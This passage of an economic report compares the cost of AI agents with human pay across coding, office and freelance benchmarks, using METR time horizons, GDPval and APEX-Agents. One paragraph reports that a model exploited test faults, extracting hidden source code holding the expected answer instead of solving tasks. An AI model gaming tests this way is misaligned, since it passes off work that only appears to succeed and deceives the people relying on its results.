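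The cost of running Artificial Analysis' test suite has also risen. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists $109 for GPT-4o and $81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A later article from the same company, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, lists $859 for GPT-5.1 and $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5, leading models in late 2025. In June 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported $3,357 for GPT-5.5 and $4,685 for Claude Opus 4.8.

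These bills overstate the trend, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests over time, and costs per task are only comparable if the tasks stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task in Artificial Analysis (2026), dated 1 September, and $7.63 eight days later in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' profile *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives $10.85. The model's input and output prices were the same throughout.

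Comparisons within one version of the suite are safer, and in 2026 they are mixed:

- **Claude Fable 5.1** cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the cut in the cached price, it would have cost 64% more.
- **GPT-6 Astra** cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its tokens cost 150% more. OpenAI says that it trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.
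- **Gemini 4 Neon**, from Google, cost about 17% less per task than its predecessor and scored slightly higher.

Models with the same score can also differ widely in cost. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score with about a third of the output tokens, and it cost $3.26 per task while Fable cost $7.63. The two also tied on coding tasks, where Astra was about 40% cheaper. Their list prices for input and output were identical, so comparing list prices alone would not have shown the difference.

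Buyers can partly choose how much they spend on frontier models, because most leading models now have effort settings. Across the five settings of Fable 5.1, output tokens varied 11-fold, and the score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost from $2.72 to $3.76 per task. Testers usually report results at the highest setting, which makes frontier work look more expensive than it is for a buyer who can accept a slightly lower score.

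Costs rise steeply with the length of the task. On simulated office projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files, Claude Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task and Fable 5 cost $22.30 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 also did better work, so Fable 5 was not worth its higher cost on these projects.

### How long a new ability stays expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress creates a lasting cost because newer training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, but someone has to pay for the longer output every time a model does the task.

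In its 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes that the cost burden will last. Suppose the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model needs $50,000 of computing to do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the slower end of Epoch AI's range, the job will cost $2,000 after two years.

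The same reasoning gives the wait until an agent becomes cheaper than a person. If the job costs *C* with the agent and *H* with a person, and the agent's cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is log(*C*/*H*) / log(*g*). The table assumes that a person would do the $50,000 job for $2,000.

| Annual fall in cost | Source of the rate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Lowest band of science scores | 6.1 years |
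| 5-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 range, slow end | 2.0 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 range, fast end | 1.4 years |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's 2025 median | 10 months |

Whether cost delays automation by months or by years depends on the assumed rate at which inference costs fall. If an agent starts out only twice as expensive as a person, even a fivefold annual fall makes their costs equal in about five months.

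Epoch AI gives reasons to expect costs to fall more slowly in practice. Much of the saving comes from distilling large models into small ones, and heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. They also do disproportionately well on standard tests, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real jobs. There may also be a size below which no model can be a good general agent, however well its developers distil it. For a long task with many chances to fail, the cheapest model with the required test score may not adequately replace the model that first did the job.

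### Which trend belongs in which calculation

Multiplying a known number of tokens by the price per token gives the bill, provided that cached input is calculated separately. But the price per token is a poor guide to future costs, because the number of tokens per task can change as quickly as the price.

To estimate when agents will become cheaper than humans at a job they can already do, a forecaster needs the cost of a fixed level of performance. It is reasonable to assume that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for recently acquired abilities and more slowly for easy work, with a wide range for software. The ideal data would follow the cost of the whole task at constant quality. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* comes close by tracking the cost per task for models above set levels of general capability.

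A company that switches to every new flagship model should budget using the frontier cost per task, multiplied by the number of tasks it expects to run. It will save on older work only if it moves that work to cheaper models.

The choice of model also determines what a rising value-to-cost ratio means. Using the cheapest adequate model each year on a fixed set of tasks would raise the inference-only ratio 5- to 10-fold a year, even if agents learned to do nothing new. A rise of that size would therefore not show that progress is accelerating. With the newest model each year, the ratio rises only if the value of the accepted work grows faster than the spending on it. If spending and value per task both triple, the ratio stays flat even though the agents are doing much more valuable work.

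## Software tasks: agent cost against engineers' pay

Software has the best data on both sides of the ratio. METR has timed skilled people on most tasks in its time-horizon tests and records how many tokens each agent uses. Published estimates of the inference-only ratio based on these data still range from about 0.3 to more than 30 for tasks near the limit of what an agent can do.

### Time horizons in 2026

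The longest horizon METR has measured rose from about two hours in August 2025 to about a working week in late 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11 hours |
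| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she already thought that forecast looked too cautious.

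METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate, which was based on models from 2019 to early 2025. The trend applies to work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

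All the recent figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have measured human times. In the January version of its test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Most of the human times in the November version are also estimates.

Errors in human task times affect both the horizon and the estimated value of the work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would change a value-to-cost ratio of 33 to between about 14 and 77.

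Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts these runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to a buyer, who has no use for a program that only appears to work. Other models have the same problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

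### Ord's argument that hourly costs are rising

A longer horizon doesn't make an agent better value if the cost of reaching it grows faster than the horizon. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord proposed comparing agents by their hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by that horizon in hours of human work. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

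To get this figure, Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots time horizon against spending per task, both on logarithmic scales. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending because METR lets agents keep working until their results stop improving, and sometimes for much longer. On the chart, the line for human engineers rises steadily, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten as extra spending brings smaller gains.

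On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each agent, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that touches the agent's curve. The agent's hourly cost is lowest at the point of contact, which Ord called the sweet spot. Ord also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it lies close to the peak performance that METR reports.

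The table shows some of Ord's hourly costs. The last column divides the human engineers' $120 an hour by each one.

| Agent | Where on its curve | Cost per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 300 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 3 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 0.3 |

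At its full horizon, o3 would cost about three times as much as an engineer and still fail half the time. Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that growing spending explained part of METR's trend. If so, new abilities will first appear at impractical prices, and their use in real work will fall further behind the trend.

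Ord also listed weaknesses in the analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend. Some curves jumped at the end because the agents did not submit their answers until then. The costs of the OpenAI models seemed to be estimates based on o1, an expensive older model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

### Evidence for a high and steady ratio

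A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The author selected each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon, estimated what each run cost, and compared that with human pay for the same task. For the leading models of the time, the typical cost was about 3% of human pay, which is an inference-only ratio of about 33. The ratio did not fall from one generation of models to the next, even as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

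The reply also measured an affordable horizon, the longest task on which an agent has at least an even chance of succeeding for less than a set share of human pay. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a quarter of human pay, capped at 1/32 of it, or not capped.

Under the tightest limit, a firm stops every run when its cost reaches 1/32 of human pay. If half of the runs succeed, the firm pays for two runs per success on average, which together cost at most 1/16 of human pay. The ratio of human pay to agent cost, including failures, is then at least 16.

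### Why the two methods disagree

METR's chart shows the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost less. Ord divided this maximum by the 50% horizon, but the tasks that reach the maximum are often much longer than the horizon.

A longer horizon requires a larger budget because METR fits its curve to tasks of every length. When a higher spending limit lets an agent finish a few more four-hour tasks, the curve shifts and the horizon gets longer, even if nothing changes on one-hour tasks. Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $1 and four-hour tasks for $12, or $3 an hour, and its successes on the longer tasks raise its horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $12 by 1.6 hours and gives $7.50 an hour, which is more than the agent's hourly cost on either length of task.

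The same thing happens with GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needs a budget of at least $10 per task before its horizon reaches that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon comes from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across the models in the reply, dividing the budget by the horizon gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs. Because this error varies so much between models, it could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

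The reply's method is better for estimating what a typical success costs, but a ratio of 33 is still too favourable to agents because it leaves out failed runs, which the buyer also pays for. If a failure costs as much as a success, the ratio at the 50% horizon drops to about 17. For some models, failures cost even more than successes. Including them noticeably raised the median cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, though it did not reveal a rising trend. Agents may also succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

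The data gave only a total token count for each run, so the reply's author estimated costs by pricing every token at the average of the input and output rates. Agents read far more than they write, mostly from the cache, so this would overstate costs if the totals include everything the agents reread. However, the estimates roughly matched the exact costs for the few tasks where METR had recorded them. METR also used different scaffolds for different models, which makes comparisons between generations less reliable.

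Ord's concern is partly valid, because an agent's longest horizon depends on some expensive runs. A firm that sets a low spending limit per task will get a somewhat shorter horizon than the published one. But METR's data don't support the stronger claim that a typical hour of agent work is becoming more expensive relative to engineers' pay.

If the ratio near the horizon really was steady, it did not show how fast agents were improving, because it stayed roughly the same while the length of task they could do doubled many times.

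### How the ratio falls as tasks get longer

An agent that is worth its cost on tasks at its horizon may not be worth it on much longer ones, because it fails at them more often. A simple model gives the task length at which it breaks even. Let *w* be human pay per hour, *k* the agent's cost per hour of human working time, *T* the length of the task in human hours and *h* the agent's 50% horizon. Suppose that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every point in the task. Its chance of success is then 2^(−*T*/*h*), which is one half when *T* is *h* and one quarter when *T* is 2*h*.

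An attempt costs *kT*, so the cost-of-pass is *kT* divided by 2^(−*T*/*h*). The finished task is worth *wT*. Dividing value by cost gives:

ratio = (*w*/*k*) · 2^(−*T*/*h*)

The agent breaks even where the ratio is 1, which means:

*T* = *h* · log₂(*w*/*k*)

If the agent costs 3% of human pay, *w*/*k* is about 33, and its base-2 logarithm is about 5.1. The agent therefore breaks even on tasks about five times as long as its horizon, or about 61 hours for a 12-hour horizon. Making the agent ten times cheaper adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, horizons, which is another 40 hours. Doubling its horizon at the same hourly cost adds 61 hours. In this model, cutting the agent's price raises the break-even length much less than improving its horizon by the same factor.

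### Testing the assumptions

A constant failure rate fits METR's results poorly. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about 32% of its 50% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that this would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR's estimate was 1 hour 3 minutes. METR later revised both estimates. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate implies, and their success declines more gradually as tasks get longer.

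In METR's own curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the success rate declines more gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a success rate of about 1/[1 + (*T*/*h*)^0.81]. The table compares the two curves for an agent that costs 3% of human pay.

| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Ratio | Success on the logistic curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
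| Half the horizon | 71% | 24 | 64% | 21 |
| The horizon | 50% | 17 | 50% | 17 |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 8 | 36% | 12 |
| 5 horizons | 3% | 1 | 21% | 7 |
| 10 horizons | 0.1% | 0.03 | 13% | 4 |

On the logistic curve, the break-even task length is about 70 horizons, and a tenfold price cut makes it about 17 times longer. The conclusion that price matters little therefore depends on assuming a constant failure rate. Neither break-even length has been measured. For GPT-5, 70 horizons would be about 160 hours, and METR has very little data on tasks that long.

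In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that even the logistic curve is too simple. Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length were for AI, without assuming a particular relationship. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose roughly with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Other kinds of work may follow no such curve. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, success does not fall with task length.

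The formula also assumes that an agent's cost rises in proportion to task length, but an agent that rereads its whole record in every round should cost more per hour on long tasks. In METR's data, successful runs on longer tasks cost a smaller share of human pay, but this probably reflects which tasks the agents finished. If they finished only the cheap long tasks, the cost of those runs is a poor guide to the cost of the others.

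The formula gives the average return when an agent tries each task in a batch once. It can't be used to work out the cost of getting one particular task done, because agents fail some tasks near their horizon on every attempt.

A horizon measured on test tasks may also greatly overstate the horizon for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published for internal research tasks. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect, since Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons. Because the break-even length is proportional to *h* on both curves, a horizon a tenth as long would make the break-even length a tenth as long too.

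### From test tasks to real projects

Code that passes automated tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

Rejections on this scale can turn a large apparent gain into a loss. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, or $240. An agent's attempt costs 3% of that, or $7.20, and checking the result takes half an hour, or $60. The table shows the outcome if half of the attempts are acceptable, and the outcome if maintainers then reject half of those.

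| Acceptable attempts | Inference-only ratio | Full-cost ratio | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 1.8 | $53 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.9 | −$7 |

The estimate of two hours for the engineer may also be too high. The people METR times are skilled but new to the code, and METR says they probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. An agent that does a two-hour task may therefore save much less than two hours for an engineer who already knows the code.

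METR's controlled trials avoid this problem because the developers worked on projects they already knew. In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

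METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new participants (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once were hard to time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another source of evidence.

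The trials measure how much time AI saves a developer, whereas the horizon tests measure whole tasks that an agent does alone, and this makes a large difference to the ratio. If the AI costs 3% of the developer's pay, an 18% saving in time gives a ratio of 6, and a 4% saving gives 1.3. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, so it would not have been worth using on those tasks even if the computing had been free. Agents have improved a great deal since these trials, so the savings are probably larger now.

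## Office work: the cost of expert review

Automated tests can check much of an agent's code, but an expert has to read a contract summary or a sales forecast. In office work, this review costs far more than the computing, so the inference-only and full-cost ratios differ greatly. The best data on both come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional office tasks.

### How GDPval measures quality

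GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations with high total pay in which people work mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product that a professional delivered. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prices an order in a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm uses two field reports to write a report on an insurance claim.

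The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. They report that half of the 220 tasks OpenAI made public are worth less than $175, but the most valuable is worth more than $4,100.

Experts from the same occupation scored a model on the public tasks by comparing its work with the professional's, without labels on either. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert found the model's work at least as good. Each comparison took more than an hour, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Some could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

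### Scores since 2025

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%. GPT-5 reached 38.8%, as CoinGeek reported. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro achieved this score, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. The website AI Prompt Packs gives 83% for the later GPT-5.4, but the figure is second-hand.

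Developers now often quote GDPval-AA, a cheaper version run by Artificial Analysis. It uses the 220 public tasks, but AI judges compare the models' work in pairs, and their verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set the professionals' work at 1,000 on this scale. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a rating of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol but no human-graded rate.

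Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 748 points means winning about 99% of comparisons. Using that as a success rate in a cost calculation would be a mistake, because no human expert made the comparisons. OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only 66% of the time.

Artificial Analysis has since anchored the scale to a DeepSeek model instead of people. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1* with a rating of 1866, though several rivals were within the margin of error. The rating measures how Opus 5.5 compares with other models, but not how often its work is as good as a professional's.

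### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18

OpenAI reported that leading models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* notes that these figures count only the model's running time and list prices. They leave out the time and cost of having people supervise the model and correct its work.

On the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put the professional's average cost per task at $361 and the average time at 404 minutes. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper and 90 times faster, which works out at about 76 cents and four and a half minutes.

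The researchers then added the cost of review. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, which cost $86. In the first scenario, the single attempt described earlier, the expected cost is *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*. For GPT-5, this is $0.76 for computing, $86 for review and 61% of the professional's $361 cost, for a total of about $307. Dividing $361 by $307 gives a cost advantage of 1.18.

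In the other scenario, the expert runs and reviews the model up to *n* times before taking over:

cost with *n* tries = (*c* + *r*) · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]/*p* + (1 − *p*)^*n* · *H*

As *n* grows, this approaches (*c* + *r*)/*p*. The table shows how many times cheaper the work becomes under each assumption. The dollar savings follow from the paper's averages.

| Model | Success rate | Computing only | One try | Unlimited tries | Saving with one try |
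|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 | $54 |

The models are ranked in the wrong order when only computing costs are counted. GPT-4o then looks like by far the best value, even though a firm that used it would lose money because its success rate is below the break-even rate of about 24%. The time savings also shrink once expert review is counted. GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 times faster with one try and 1.39 times faster with unlimited tries.

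The column for unlimited tries also gives the full-cost ratio, because *H* divided by (*c* + *r*)/*p* equals the value of accepted work, *pH*, divided by *c* + *r*. GPT-5's full-cost ratio is therefore about 1.6. Its inference-only ratio falls from 474 to 185 when we count only the 39% of its work that is good enough to accept. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the inference-only ratio fell from about 650 to 185, while the full-cost ratio tripled. Someone who looked only at the inference-only ratio would have concluded that agents were becoming worse value for office work.

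### How reliable the estimates are

The calculation probably overstates the savings in one respect, because it multiplies the average success rate by the average cost of a task. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so their successes were mostly on cheaper work. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of $100 and $600 jobs, and succeeds on 60% of the $100 jobs and 20% of the $600 jobs. Multiplying the averages (40% and $350) gives $140 of accepted work per job, but the true figure is $90.

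The review cost may also be too low, because it comes from graders who could compare the model's work with a professional's version of the same work. A reviewer in a firm would have only the agent's version and might need longer to find a wrong figure or a missing clause.

The formulas can also understate the models' value, because they treat every piece of work that loses to the professional's as worthless, even though many of these pieces were usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that work needed redoing, about 82% of GPT-5's output would be usable and its full-cost ratio would be 3.4. That ratio is an upper limit, because a weaker report is usually worth less than a good one.

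The researchers also ignored the cost of reviewing a professional's work, although many firms review that work too. They note that a professional who retries would improve the instructions and get faster at reviewing, which would make retries more valuable than they appear in the table. But the formula for repeated tries treats attempts as independent, which overstates the value of retrying.

None of the scenarios includes the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or about 1.8% of all its output, as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. If the $86 review caught every catastrophic mistake, preventing those alone would pay for the review once each did more than about $4,700 of damage.

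### The calculation with a 2026 success rate

The next table is this report's own calculation. It uses GDPval's figures of $361 for the professional and $86 for the review, and assumes that computing costs $10 per task. Leading models cost less than that per task on the general test suite that Artificial Analysis ran in September, but more on its long office projects.

| Success rate | Basis | Inference-only ratio | Full-cost ratio | Cost advantage with one try | Saving with one try |
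|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only | 22 | 2.3 | 1.5 | $121 |
| 74% | GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties | 27 | 2.8 | 1.9 | $171 |
| 83% | GPT-5.4, second-hand figure | 30 | 3.1 | 2.3 | $204 |
| 100% | Upper limit | 36 | 3.8 | 3.8 | $265 |

The row for wins and ties best matches the original analysis. Patwardhan and colleagues define their success rate as wins only, but the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is almost identical to its win-or-tie rate.

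At a 74% success rate, the saving per task is about three times the saving with GPT-5. The price of computing, assumed here to be $10, has little effect on the full-cost ratio, which would stay between 2.5 and 3.1 at any price from $1 to $20. Over the same range, the inference-only ratio would fall from 267 to 13. Halving the cost of review would raise the full-cost ratio to 5.0, a much larger gain than free computing would bring.

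A firm that has to pay for review should therefore usually choose the most capable model over the cheapest. Each percentage point of success saves $3.61 of professional work per task, so a model that costs $10 more per task is worth the extra money if its success rate is about three points higher. For GPT-5, raising the reasoning effort added up to 6.1 points, worth about $22 per task.

Skipping the review would raise the ratio most, but agents are not yet consistent enough for that to be safe in general. Artificial Analysis also tests agents on 80 questions that a business or data analyst might answer from spreadsheets and documents, running each question five times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five runs.

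### Banking, consulting and law

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Mercor, covers better-paid work. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and a typical task takes about two hours. One task is to value the payments shareholders would receive if a company became a property investment trust, and another is to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law.

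An AI judge checks each answer against a list of required points, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. This standard differs from GDPval's. An answer that misses one point fails even if a client would have accepted it, and an answer can pass even if a professional would have written it better.

In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February. By late November, Qwen4 Max led Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1%.

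Some of this rise may come from changes in how testers run the agents. Artificial Analysis uses its own scaffold and leaves out 28 tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use office software, warns against comparing its APEX-Agents scores directly with Mercor's, because Mercor uses the highest reasoning setting and a newer set of tools.

The lowest costs per task on Artificial Analysis' version are under a cent for the small model gpt-oss-20b, 7 cents for Nemotron 3 Super and 20 cents for gpt-oss-120b. These costs are far below the value of the work. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600.

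Nobody has published a review cost for these tasks. If review costs a quarter of what the professional would charge, roughly as in GDPval, and computing costs very little, the full-cost ratio is about four times the success rate. Under these assumptions, the ratio rose from about 1.0 in January to 2.4 in November. For the lawyer's $600 task, a $10 computing bill would lower the November ratio only to about 2.2.

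### What the tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher on these tests to be more useful, but the tasks are much tidier than most office work. The agent gets a single set of complete instructions, works alone and submits one result. In a real job, a worker often has to find out what a client wants, ask questions and revise a draft after comments. GDPval also supplies only the files that the task needs. APEX-Agents is somewhat more realistic because it adds duplicate files and unfinished work from unrelated projects, but neither test includes a company's wider policies and strategy.

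Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A firm can supply that context, but someone has to spend time writing it down. Suppose an agent needs an hour more explanation than a colleague would, which costs about $50. In the calculation with a 74% success rate, this lowers the full-cost ratio from 2.8 to 1.8 but leaves the inference-only ratio unchanged.

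Some of the tests' flaws work against the agents. Professionals and AI models revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder, so agents may do better on typical work in these fields. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the test's scaffold holds agents back, because it gives them 79 unfamiliar tools when many agents could do the same work by writing code. But about 5% of GDPval tasks require a forecast or analysis of a period that is now in the past, which makes them easier for newer models.

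### The ratio for office work

On this evidence, the inference-only ratio for clearly specified tasks of about a day is between 20 and 200, depending mostly on which model a firm uses. The full-cost ratio was about 1.6 for GPT-5 in 2025 and probably between 2 and 3 for the best models of early 2026. Newer models are likely to do better, but it is hard to know by how much without human-graded results. As long as an expert reviews everything at GDPval's cost, the full-cost ratio cannot exceed 4.2, even if the agent is free and never fails.

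These averages combine occupations with very different results. In 2025, the strongest models nearly matched professionals on tasks from government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. The full-cost ratio can easily be below 1 when the instructions are vague or the agent seldom succeeds.

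## Freelance projects: agent spending against the price clients paid

GDPval's value figures come from estimated hours and wages, but freelance projects usually have an actual sale price. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 such projects and compares their work with what a professional delivered.

### The projects and the judges

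The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, audio and data analysis. In one, the client wants five short animations that show off a new pair of earbuds. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. The known prices add up to $143,991, with a mean of $632.60 and a median of $200. Prices are missing for 5% of the projects, so dividing the total by all 240 gives about $600. One $22,500 project makes up nearly a sixth of the total.

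Most prices are what a client paid, but some are the professional's estimate of a fair price. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes the test easier than freelancing in general. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and this makes the test harder. An agent's score is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work it could do.

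Three people judge each piece of work by asking whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In 2025, each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, and the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That agreement rate is weak evidence that the judgments are reliable when almost everything fails, since two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. More usefully, the researchers rechecked every success and 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no wrongly rejected work among the 50, but a sample of that size can't rule out wrong rejections on up to 5.8% of projects, which is more than twice the best score at the time.

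### The four measures

Mazeika and colleagues report four results for the agents:

- The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.
- The Elo score rates agents against one another, with the professionals at 1,000, so it can register progress on projects that no agent completes.
- Dollars earned is the total price of the projects that the agent completed, using what the professional charged.
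- Autoflation is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls when the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each project.

The formula for autoflation is:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

Here *H* is the professional's price for a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest agent that completed it. If every agent failed, *A* is infinite, so the formula uses *H* and omits the cost of the failed attempts. It also omits the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

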